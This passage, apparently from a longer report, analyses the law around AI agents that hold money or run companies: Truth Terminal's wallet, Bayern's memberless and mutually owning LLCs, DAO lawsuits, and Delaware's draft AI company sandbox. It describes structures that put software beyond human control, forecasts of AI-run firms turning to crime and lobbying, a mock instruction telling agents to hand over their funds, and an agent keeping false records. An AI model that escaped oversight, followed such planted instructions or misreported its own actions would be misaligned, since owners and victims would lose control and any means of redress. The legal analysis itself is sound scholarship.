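Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey built it by training Llama, an open model from Meta, on his conversations with Claude. Many of its posts were about the "Goatse Gospel", a joke religion named after an obscene internet picture. According to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024), Ayrey let the bot write freely, but he filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to.

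In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered money to Truth Terminal, an AI bot. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked for "a CPU to call my own", funds for further training and some financial security, and Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

That October, an unknown person created a cryptocurrency named Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after the joke religion. An X user invited Truth Terminal to post a wallet address. It did, and soon had about 1.93 million GOAT tokens. When the price reached $0.52, they were worth $1 million, and news outlets called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Other people then sent the wallet their own tokens, hoping the attention would raise those tokens' price.

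Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token with a paper value of $43 million. More than half of that value was in a single donated token, BORI. Few of the tokens had enough buyers for anyone to sell a large holding without crashing the price, so the wallet's contents could not have been sold for $43 million. Ayrey arranged a private sale of 15 million Fartcoin, another joke currency, to a buyer who was supposed to keep them for the long term.

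Truth Terminal could not have made that sale itself, because Ayrey controlled the wallet. He consulted the bot about what to do, but Lazar notes that it could act only through him, so it was pointless to try to trick it into sending its tokens away.

### The foundation

Ayrey had said that he planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet. Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* reports that a review instead found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the management of the project. In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to take these over. It can hire staff and buy computer hardware for the bot. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes the foundation as a short-term arrangement, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

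That would take a change in the law, which some people want. For now, the foundation can own the tokens but Truth Terminal can't. The fortune has probably also shrunk a great deal. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026) puts Fartcoin at about 20 cents, 92% below its peak of $2.48. Truth Terminal's wallet still had $7.4 million of Fartcoin after the private sale, when the price was $1.45. If the foundation kept all of it, that holding would be worth about $1 million at 20 cents.

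### Having the key and owning the money

A crypto wallet depends on a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers. The network carries out any transfer with a valid signature and does not check who signed it. Courts decide ownership separately. In a 2023 Singapore case, *ByBit v Ho Kai Xin*, an employee who handled payroll for a crypto exchange sent about 4.2 million digital dollars to wallets she controlled. The court held that they still belonged to the exchange and that she had to return them.

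An AI agent can therefore have the key to a wallet without owning what's in it, much as Luna has the shop's payment card. This is becoming common. In February 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet", according to The Block, quoted in White's *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*. White responded with a mock instruction telling such agents to send her everything.

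If an agent obeyed an instruction like that from a real thief, the tokens would be gone within seconds. Only the owner could sue to get them back, and would first have to find the thief. The foundation would now be the one to sue over Truth Terminal's tokens.

Tax also falls on a person. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to the project without leaving Ayrey with an enormous tax bill based on their paper value. Suppose a tax authority treated $43 million of tokens as his income and charged 40%. Ayrey, not Truth Terminal, would owe $17.2 million. If the tokens then fell by 92% before he could sell, they would be worth $3.4 million, and he would have to pay the rest of the tax from his other money.

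If Ayrey had died while the tokens were in his name, his heirs would have inherited them, whatever he had promised the bot, but could not have moved them without the key. A foundation avoids the inheritance problem because it does not die with its founder. It still needs several people with keys, or one accident could lock up everything it owns. An agent with its own key could go on trading after the owner's death with money that now belonged to the heirs.

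If Ayrey had owned the tokens, his creditors could also have claimed them. If he had failed to repay a personal loan, for example, the lender could have asked a court to make him hand them over, even though the loan had nothing to do with Truth Terminal. Moving the tokens to a foundation generally protects them from his later debts, but courts can undo a transfer made to cheat existing creditors. The foundation's own creditors can still claim the tokens.

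All of this holds only if some human can move the money. A judge can jail a person who refuses to give up a key, but not a piece of software. If the only copy of the key were inside an agent's system, the court would have to order whoever ran the computers to extract it, and a careful designer could make that impossible. Shavell's judgment-proof injurer can't fully pay a victim because he has too few assets, but the owner of a wallet like this could have millions and the victim still might not collect anything.

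## Companies with no human members: the memberless LLC and the DAO

Truth Terminal's tokens went to a foundation because software cannot own anything. More than ten years earlier, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had described a way around this that needs no change in the law. A program can't be a legal person, but it can control a company, which is one, if the company's rules require it to follow the program's decisions and no human is left who could change those rules.

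### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin let a program take payments and pay its own bills. Before Bitcoin, programs could move large sums only through accounts that belonged to a person or a company. Bayern's example is a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to install and refill the machines. That software would still have no legal identity, so it could not own the machines or sue a supplier.

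In the 1980s, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation becoming ownerless by buying back all its own shares. Bayern found an easier route in the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract, the operating agreement. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a corporation's managers must be human, while other firms may have any legal person as a manager. An AI agent is neither human nor a legal person, so Bayern has the operating agreement give legal effect to the agent's decisions without appointing it to any position.

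Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the program runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

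Suppose Ines had set up her tea business as an LLC and followed these steps. The company would still own the tea and the money in the bank, and if the agent ordered chamomile, the company would owe the price. But nobody could dismiss the agent, change its instructions or take out the profit. The profit would stay in the company unless the operating agreement directed it elsewhere, such as to a charity.

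A customer with an allergy could still sue the company. Bayern notes that the software would have to be able to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose every case by default, though the founder could put a lawyer on retainer in advance. The customer might also sue Ines, because limited liability would not protect her from claims over her own carelessness, and releasing a badly designed agent could count as careless.

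Few founders would give away a profitable business, but Bayern expects some to do it for the technical challenge and others to create a service that charges only enough to cover its costs, as many cooperatives and mutual insurers do.

### What happens when the last member leaves

The founder's withdrawal is the weak point, because many statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members. Section 701(a)(3) of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The delay is meant for ordinary cases, such as a death, in which somebody needs time to take over. An article on Technical.ly gives the example of a firm whose partners have all died, and Manns and Todd point out in *Issues Arising Upon the Death of the Sole Member* that most people who start a business alone choose an LLC, whose only member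 will eventually die.

Bayern argues that the founder can override this rule, because section 110(c) of the model act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change and the 90-day limit is not among them. Some state laws are more explicit. Nevada's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives an LLC 180 days without members "or such other period" as its own documents provide. Bayern (2019) quotes the same phrase from New York's statute in a shorter piece for Oxford University's law faculty. The phrase sets no maximum, so on this reading a founder could set the period at 500 years.

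The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he argues that an LLC stops being one when the last person leaves, because New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". He also thinks courts would reject the scheme as absurd, because legislators never meant to hand companies over to software.

Bayern has good answers on the definitions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute lets an LLC exist for a while with no members. Virginia allows an LLC to begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member. Even after dissolution, the company continues to exist while somebody sells its assets and pays its debts, which can take years.

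The 500-year clause is harder to defend. Legislators wrote the grace period to give an heir or a buyer time to step in, and a judge could reasonably refuse to let it nullify the rule.

But somebody would first have to bring the case. Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. They have no obvious legal claim, and a court that dissolved the company would have to decide who gets the house. Creditors would usually want the company to exist, since they hope to collect from its assets. The founder's heirs might have the best reason to challenge the arrangement, because they could argue that the property should have come to them.

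### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's other method never leaves an LLC without a member. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that defer to the program, then makes each a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Delaware's corporation law stops shares held in this circular way from voting, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

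In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the New York statute and the model act questionable but accepts that a pair of companies like this would work. According to Bayern, even Scherer appears to concede that little in the statutes would stop such workarounds in practice.

A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines a founder paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. The founder then pays 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no. Even if the other 980 all voted to stop the program, they would be ten votes short. Using a single friendly member would be simpler, but that person could rewrite the agreement and take the money.

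Some states have passed laws against AI personhood, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines those of Idaho and Utah. Such laws probably wouldn't prevent Bayern's construction, because the legal person in it is an ordinary LLC.

### LoPucki's case that nobody will close the gap

Bayern once wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the result. LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks competition between governments makes that impossible. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the company law of the place where it registered still governs it, so one permissive state is enough to let software-controlled companies operate widely. A state that banned them would lose registration fees without preventing them. Those fees made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. What Hoel and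 Aguirre call M-corps, companies run by AI with no human in real control, could avoid a ban in the same way by registering abroad.

LoPucki expects software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where having nobody to jail is the greatest advantage. An anonymous LLC could match paid killers with customers and pass its fees through layers of other companies. If software-controlled companies became rich before legislators acted, they could also spend money to influence elections, as American corporations are allowed to do, and oppose the laws meant to restrain them.

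LoPucki argues that, to prevent this, governments would have to regulate how developers program advanced AI, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company disclose the humans who ultimately own or control it, and trace money across borders. LoPucki had evidence that disclosure was poor. The political scientist J.C. Sharman had emailed 54 firms in 22 countries that set up companies for clients, and 17 were willing to do so without independent proof of identity. Sharman then opened an account for a Nevada company at one of America's five largest banks with a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. The bank's check was lax, but it still involved a human's licence, so an AI agent would have needed an accomplice or a forged one.

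LoPucki was too pessimistic about Congress. LoPucki's article cited an estimate that a federal disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress enacted one, the Corporate Transparency Act, at the start of 2021. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, counts that act and similar European rules as a partial answer to LoPucki's concerns. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. The exemption covers the kind of LLC that Bayern describes, which seems to support LoPucki's view that such rules are hard to keep in place.

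Bayern replies to such fears that a company without human members is still subject to the law. Regulators can fine it, customers can sue it and the state can dissolve it. People already use ordinary LLCs to hide property, and Bayern thinks the law should address the harm and leave the company form alone. Bayern has moved close to LoPucki's view on whether governments could stop these companies. The Oxford piece concludes that stopping them would take "a fundamental overhaul of business law".

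### Gervais and Nay's case for letting AI in

In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an essay in *Science*, Gervais and Nay (2023) see the same opening as an opportunity. They expect entities that no human directs to enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. They would not try to ban powerful AI. If an AI system were put inside a company, anyone it harmed could sue the company. Developers could also build legal rules into AI agents and train other agents to check that they comply. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* warns that such entities could escape human control if lawmakers neglect or mishandle the problem.

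A named defendant is better than none, but if two companies own only each other and $500, a customer who wins $100,000 in court will collect only $500. Veil piercing wouldn't help much, because each company's only owner is the other. Shavell's remedies, compulsory insurance or minimum assets, would therefore matter more here than in an ordinary firm. Gervais and Nay's proposal also assumes that the threat of a lawsuit would change what the program does, which depends on whether its designer programmed it to protect the company's money.

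### No known example

No software-controlled company without human members is publicly known to exist, and no court has ruled on one. Brensing describes a pilot, still in development, in which AI systems would operate through limited companies in the European Union, but holding companies under human control would own those companies.

Such a company could exist unnoticed. Operating agreements are private, most American states do not ask who owns a new LLC, and Bayern points out that a founder could simply name a false member. But a lack of money more likely explains why no such company is known. In 2018 LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run a sophisticated business program would cost $500,000 to $1 million. An agent on rented computing now costs very little, as Mona's café shows, but the businesses that Mona and Luna run both lose money. Andon Labs can cover those losses, whereas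 a company with no owner would have nobody to put in more capital and would probably go bankrupt within months.

### How a regulator sued Ooki DAO

Courts have ruled on a different kind of business that tried to operate without an owner, the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). A DAO is a group that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their terms automatically. These programs are stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People who hold the group's tokens usually vote on what it should do. Many DAOs never registered as a legal entity of any kind.

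Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 they transferred control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Kistner had told supporters that the founders would be unable to comply with regulators' requests because "we've given it all to the community".

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, disagreed. In September 2022 it announced a $250,000 settlement with Bean, Kistner and bZeroX, and sued the DAO for offering leveraged trading illegally and failing to check customers' identities.

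A lawsuit cannot go ahead until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki DAO had no office or officers. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Crypto industry groups objected that the DAO was a technology and that the CFTC should find and sue the individuals who had broken the law. Judge William Orrick, in the federal court in San Francisco, had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner as well, because both held tokens. In December 2022 he ruled that the DAO had been properly notified and that the CFTC could sue it as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company.

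The CFTC won *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared to defend the DAO. The court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and registering with the CFTC, and ordered its website shut down. A default judgment is a weaker precedent than one that follows a full trial, though industry groups had contested whether a DAO could be sued.

The CFTC had defined the association as the token holders who voted. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented, partly because this definition would discourage people from taking part in a DAO's decisions. It does create an odd incentive, because a holder who votes against an illegal plan may become a member of the group held responsible for it, while one who ignores the vote may not.

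### How Lido's investors became possible partners

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* posed a greater risk to investors. Lido pools people's ether (a cryptocurrency), uses it to help run the Ethereum network, and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money. He sued the DAO and four of its large investors, arguing that the tokens were securities and that nobody had registered them as the law requires.

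His case against the investors depended on partnership law. Under the uniform act that Bayern quotes, two or more people form a partnership when they own and run a for-profit business together. They don't have to sign or register anything, and they can form one without meaning to. Each general partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a DAO were a partnership and owed $20 million, an investor with 1% of the tokens could have to pay the full amount and then try to recover the other partners' shares from them.

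In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same San Francisco court, decided that Samuels had plausibly described a general partnership. The investors had argued that Lido was not a legal entity, but Chhabria answered that, on the facts Samuels alleged, people ran it. He kept three investment firms in the case as possible general partners because Samuels alleged that they had taken a real part in governing the DAO. They were Paradigm, Dragonfly and Andreessen Horowitz, which was co-founded by the investor who sent Truth Terminal $50,000. Chhabria dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged enough about its role.

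Chhabria was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, so he had to assume that Samuels's account was true. He did not order any investor to pay or decide that everyone who owns a token is a partner.

Private plaintiffs have also used this reasoning. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers of the DAO that became Ooki sued for negligence after a thief tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. A federal judge in San Diego let them proceed on the theory that holders of the DAO's governance tokens were general partners. The transfer may therefore have made token holders liable for users' losses, though Kistner had hoped it would put the business out of regulators' reach.

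### What Wyoming and the Marshall Islands require

A DAO can avoid this risk by registering, if some government offers it a suitable legal form. In 2021, Wyoming began to let DAOs register as a special kind of LLC, whose members have limited liability. That would normally protect an investor in the position of Paradigm or Dragonfly.

Wyoming requires little of humans in return. A DAO needs at least one member and a registered agent in the state who can receive legal papers, which avoids the trouble the CFTC had serving Ooki. Its public filing has to identify the smart contracts it uses. The 2021 act allowed smart contracts to manage a DAO, provided that somebody could still update them. The act also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, but a DAO run by an active AI agent would never trigger that rule. A member of a Wyoming LLC can be another company,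 so Bayern's pair of companies might be possible there too.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that earns money by registering foreign ships and companies, passed its own DAO act in 2022. Like Wyoming's law, the act offers limited liability and requires a local registered agent. The main difference is that at least one person must pass an identity check when the DAO registers, as must anyone with a large share of the voting power. A court or regulator would therefore have at least one human name to start with, which Wyoming's law does not guarantee. A founder could still pass the check and then leave every decision to software.

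Neither law requires a human to review what the programs do, and neither requires a DAO to have insurance or a minimum amount of money. A customer of a registered DAO may therefore be worse off than a customer of Ooki, who could at least try to collect from the token holders. Bayern had suggested stricter terms in 2014, under which a state could allow companies without members if they paid a yearly fee, accepted legal papers electronically and satisfied any judgment against them in order to keep operating. Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company would still have an owner, because it must have one member.

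### From DAOs to AI-run companies

The court decisions are most useful as a warning to people who put an AI agent to work without registering a company. If three friends launch an agent that sells posters online and split the profit, they are probably general partners, whatever they call the arrangement. If the agent ruins a customer's business and a court awards $300,000, each friend could owe all of it. Someone who does this alone is a sole owner with the same unlimited liability. Showing that the agent had made every decision would not help any of them.

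The Ooki and Lido cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat companies that AI controls. Both DAOs used automated programs, but people voted on what those programs should do. No judge had to decide how the law applies when nobody chose the harmful act. The CFTC could reach Ooki through a chat window because humans were reading it, and in the Lido case, Samuels could sue investment firms with large assets.

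A lawsuit against Bayern's two companies would be easier to start, because each LLC would have a registered agent to accept the papers. Collecting on a judgment would be the difficult part. Partnership law would not make the founder liable, because the founder formed LLCs and then left them. Unless the founder had personally been careless, the customer could collect only what the two companies owned.

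## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

In June 2026 a state committee in Delaware proposed a company form that lets an AI agent make the decisions, as Bayern's pair of LLCs does, but requires an outside owner and minimum capital. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can excuse businesses from some of its rules. It would also create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new kind of legal person that could operate only inside the trial.

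### Getting into the sandbox

A Sandbox Committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part. The members are the Secretary of State (who chairs it), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists appointed by the governor, and two people appointed by the Secretary of State. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so at least seven of the ten would owe their seats to the governor, either directly or through the Secretary. The Chief Justice's seat is also awkward because the draft sends disputes over an AIC's deals to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and appeals from that court go to the Supreme Court.

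Only an entity organized under Delaware law may apply, so an individual would have to set up a company first. The applicant describes the planned business and its risks, explains how it would wind the business down, and lists every Delaware rule it wants to be exempt from. It also has to prove that it has enough capital and swear that it can switch the agent off. The committee has 30 days to decide and can extend the deadline by another 30. A state agency can veto an exemption from the rules it enforces, and Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws always apply.

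Sandboxes usually attract participants by offering exemptions, but nobody seems to know which ones an AIC would want. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the draft, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that "we'll find out when people apply". John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, said the incentive to join would be protection from liability.

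Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme would end 30 months after it starts. A company that joined in the tenth month would have only 20 months.

Before making a deal, an AIC would have to give the other party its owner's name and its own registration number. It would also have to say that the owner has some protection from liability, that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. A party that goes ahead accepts that any dispute over the deal must be heard in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury. A supplier in Oregon with an unpaid $4,000 invoice would have to sue in Delaware, which could easily cost more than the invoice.

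Read literally, the definitions bar an AIC from testing its business with individuals, which may be a drafting mistake. An AIC may test only with counterparties, a counterparty has to be an "entity", and in the sandbox chapter that word excludes individuals. On this reading, an AIC could sell tea to a shop but not to a person. But AICs must also tell their counterparties how to report consumer-protection problems, which would be odd if no counterparties were consumers.

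### Closed records and final decisions

The public would learn little about how the tests were going, because whatever a company submits to the committee would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that this raises questions about transparency and accountability. Officials could share the records with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. A public filing would show that an AIC exists and who owns it, but a journalist could not demand to see how many customers had complained.

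The draft exempts the committee from Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally lets people challenge an agency's decision in court. The committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant would be final, though someone might still bring a constitutional challenge.

The Secretary of State could also expel a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was about to break the law or harm the state's residents. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs. This power is easy to defend because a malfunctioning agent may need to be stopped quickly, but it is harder to justify preventing anyone from challenging the committee's decision to admit an agent in court.

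### An AI manager and a single owner

An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that acts towards set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager would also be the company's agent in the legal sense, a status no AI system has today. If the manager signed a contract, the other party would no longer need to argue that the software was somebody's tool.

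The owner, called the member, chooses the agent, can retrain or replace it, and is entitled to the profit. If an AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the company in the meantime. Andon Labs had to sign the lease for Andon Market. If Luna managed an AIC, the AIC could be the tenant, with Andon Labs as its member.

Each AIC has exactly one member, which under the company chapter can be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But only entities can apply to the sandbox, so every AIC would start with an entity as its member. That entity would appoint a human representative. The AIC's public certificate of formation would have to name the entity, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate does not have to name its members.

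An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's pair. A longer chain might still be possible, because an AIC could own an ordinary LLC, and the draft doesn't stop that LLC from being the member of a second AIC. To prevent this, the committee would have to notice the arrangement and refuse the application.

Under section 81-702, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits. This restriction weakens the draft's requirement that the member act towards the AIC with loyalty and care. If the member neglects the company, the claim for breach of that duty belongs to the AIC, so the member would have to sue itself. A court can appoint a receiver to wind up a failed AIC, but the draft doesn't make clear whether the receiver could bring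 the claim.

### The five-part capital test

The draft tries to make sure that each AIC has money to pay the people it harms. Under section 81-102, an AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it meets five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
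5. Its cash and cash equivalents, such as very short-term government debt, at least equal that minimum.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $250,000, Luna's shop would not have qualified, because it opened with $100,000.

For example, an AIC with $700,000 in assets, including $300,000 in cash, and $400,000 in debts meets the fourth condition, which requires assets of more than $650,000. Its cash is $50,000 above the minimum. If it also meets the first three conditions, it is adequately capitalized.

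Either the agent or the member can decide to pay out profits, but only if the company would still pass the test afterwards. This AIC could pay out just under $50,000. One cause of the judgment-proof problem is that an owner can take the gains from a risky business and leave the company with no money to pay victims. The rule makes this harder, and a member who knowingly takes too much has to return the excess.

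### What the agent knew and intended

The manager must document every action it takes in a signed record, and the signature can be electronic. This record is only as reliable as the agent that writes it, as Claudius's false notes showed. But participants must also keep their business records for two years after leaving the sandbox, and the draft's definition of a record includes everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. A court could compare the agent's account with those inputs and outputs.

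Section 81-103 deals with the state of mind that many legal claims require. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

These presumptions would help with cases like Kolt's example of the false revenue forecasts. If an AIC's agent wrote the pitch to investors and had access to the real figures, the court would presume that the company knew the forecasts were false unless the company showed otherwise.

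The presumption of knowledge is broad, because a language model can derive a huge number of facts from its training. Claudius, for example, seemed unaware of the Onion Futures Act, but a model of that kind could probably have described the law if asked. An AIC in the same position might therefore count as having known about it. The draft has no rule on how a company could rebut the presumption.

### When the member has to pay

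Section 81-303 gives the member ordinary limited liability and adds a protection more specific to AI. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the harmful act, a claimant can't make the member liable merely by arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or was its legal agent. Air Canada failed when it appeared to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. An airline that sold tickets through a well-funded AIC could make a similar argument with much more success, because the AIC would be a separate legal entity.

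If the AIC had too little capital at the time, the claimant could use those arguments but would still have to win on them. Even if the AIC had enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly to include violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. Members can also be liable under other law for their own conduct, such as carelessly training a dangerous agent.

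None of this clearly covers an agent that commits fraud on its own initiative. The presumptions about knowledge and intent apply to the agent, and the presumption of knowledge also applies to the AIC, but neither applies to the member. A victim would have to prove that the member "used" the company to commit the fraud, and a member who had never looked at the agent's work could deny that.

### Two readings of a $3 million judgment

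Suppose the AIC in the example maintains databases for other businesses. Its agent deletes a client's order records, and a court awards the client $3 million. The company now has $700,000 and owes $3.4 million.

On one reading, the shield in section 81-303 caps the member's loss, because the member does not have to pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The company had enough capital when the agent deleted the records, so the client cannot rely on agency law either. If the creditors divide the $700,000 in proportion to their claims, the client gets about $618,000, or 21 cents on the dollar. The member loses its stake of $300,000, the amount by which the assets had exceeded the debts.

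On the other reading, the member has to pay for nearly everything. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute more capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. To pass the fourth condition again, the company needs assets of more than $3.65 million, which is $3.4 million of debt plus the $250,000 minimum. It has $700,000, so the member owes about $2.95 million. After paying its debts, the company has about $250,000 left.

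| | The shield caps the loss | The member must add capital |
|---|---|---|
| New money from the member | $0 | $2.95 million |
| The client receives | $618,000 | $3 million |
| The member's total loss | $300,000 | $3 million |

The member would argue that an unlimited duty to refill the company makes the shield pointless. The creditors could answer that they are enforcing the member's own debt to the AIC, which the shield does not mention, rather than asking the member to pay the AIC's debt. The bill's public advocates describe it in a way that helps the creditors. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the shield does not apply when the member "fails to capitalize the company". But Zeberkiewicz, who drafted the bill, compares the AIC to an ordinary LLC, whose owners have no duty to refill it.

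On the wording alone, the creditors probably have the better case. Their right to enforce the duty would be of little use if the duty ended whenever a company was in serious trouble. A judge might still hesitate to find that a law presented as limiting liability makes it nearly unlimited. The drafters could settle the question by adding one sentence, for example one that caps later contributions at the minimum capital amount.

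The client could also challenge the first reading under the second condition of the capital test. A business that can destroy $3 million worth of data arguably needs more than $300,000 of its own money. If the court agreed, the AIC would not have been adequately capitalized when the agent deleted the records, and the client could use agency law.

On the second reading, the member might have to pay before any judgment. The fourth condition counts contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit. If an accountant gave the client a 20% chance of winning $3 million and valued the claim at $600,000, the member would have to contribute about $550,000 during the case. The draft sets no method for valuing such claims.

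All this helps the client only if the member has the money. The member could be an LLC created for the purpose, whose own owners would also have limited liability. The draft requires applicants to be adequately capitalized, but a member could meet that requirement with far less than $2.95 million. The committee can attach conditions to its approval, so it could insist on a guarantee from a richer parent company, or on insurance, which the draft permits but does not require.

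### How an AIC ends

An AIC dissolves when its member chooses to dissolve it, when its operating agreement requires it, or when it no longer has a member. A member that goes bankrupt ceases to be a member, so its bankruptcy would dissolve the AIC without the grace period that Bayern's memberless LLC depends on. The Court of Chancery can also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. The grounds include going 30 days without an agent, having too little capital, breaking the law and acting outside the stated purpose.

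The company then pays its creditors and gives the member whatever remains. It can set a deadline of at least 120 days for creditors it knows about, while others have three years from a published notice. If the company has already paid out the remainder, late claimants can recover from the member only what the member received after the dissolution.

This could let a worried member avoid contributing. It could dissolve the AIC on the day the client complained, then argue that a company that is closing down no longer has to stay adequately capitalized. Under the draft, a member's own dissolution does not excuse it from contributing, but there is no matching rule for the AIC's dissolution.

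The Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it, and a three-year deadline for claims could easily run past that date. The draft contains no transitional rule, so anyone bringing a claim after the Act expired would have to rely on Delaware's general law about expired statutes.

### The case for the bill

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay argue that a legal form makes an AI agent's conduct visible and traceable, and gives injured people a defined party to claim against. Nay co-wrote the 2023 essay in *Science* that supported bringing AI systems into company law. He and Patibanda-Sanchez think a ban would fail because the business would move offshore or onto anonymous computer networks that no court can reach. They also point out that lawyers once contested the modern corporation and other company forms that are now common.

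The offshore argument supports the bill less than its proponents suggest. LoPucki made a similar argument about bans, but the bill's sandbox is voluntary, publishes the owner's name and requires capital, so people who want to hide are unlikely to apply. The companies most likely to apply are those a claimant can already find. Callahan's example of AI agents at work was Morgan Stanley, an investment bank that claimants can find and sue without much difficulty. He said it was giving agents access to trading platforms.

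The bill would be more useful to people who deal with small AI-run businesses. If an agent runs an ordinary LLC with $500 in the bank, its customers may not know who owns it and would have little to collect. An AIC's customers would know the owner's name and could collect from at least some capital. They would also benefit from the presumptions about what the agent knew and intended.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that the trial would give legislators "a full record" for deciding what to do next. The committee has to publish a final report, but not until six months after the last test, and interim reports are optional. If the state took the full six months it has to start the programme, the last test could end on the day the Act expired. The final report would then be due after the Act requiring it had expired.

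Both advocates have an interest in the outcome. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the other author is the official who would run the programme. She would chair the committee and set the minimum capital. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, though Delaware's general ethics law may cover some conflicts.

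Delaware has a financial interest too. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees from companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so even 10,000 of them would add only about 0.5% to that $2 billion. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the form permanent if the trial goes well, and told colleagues that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to revenue. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

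### Comer's inquiry

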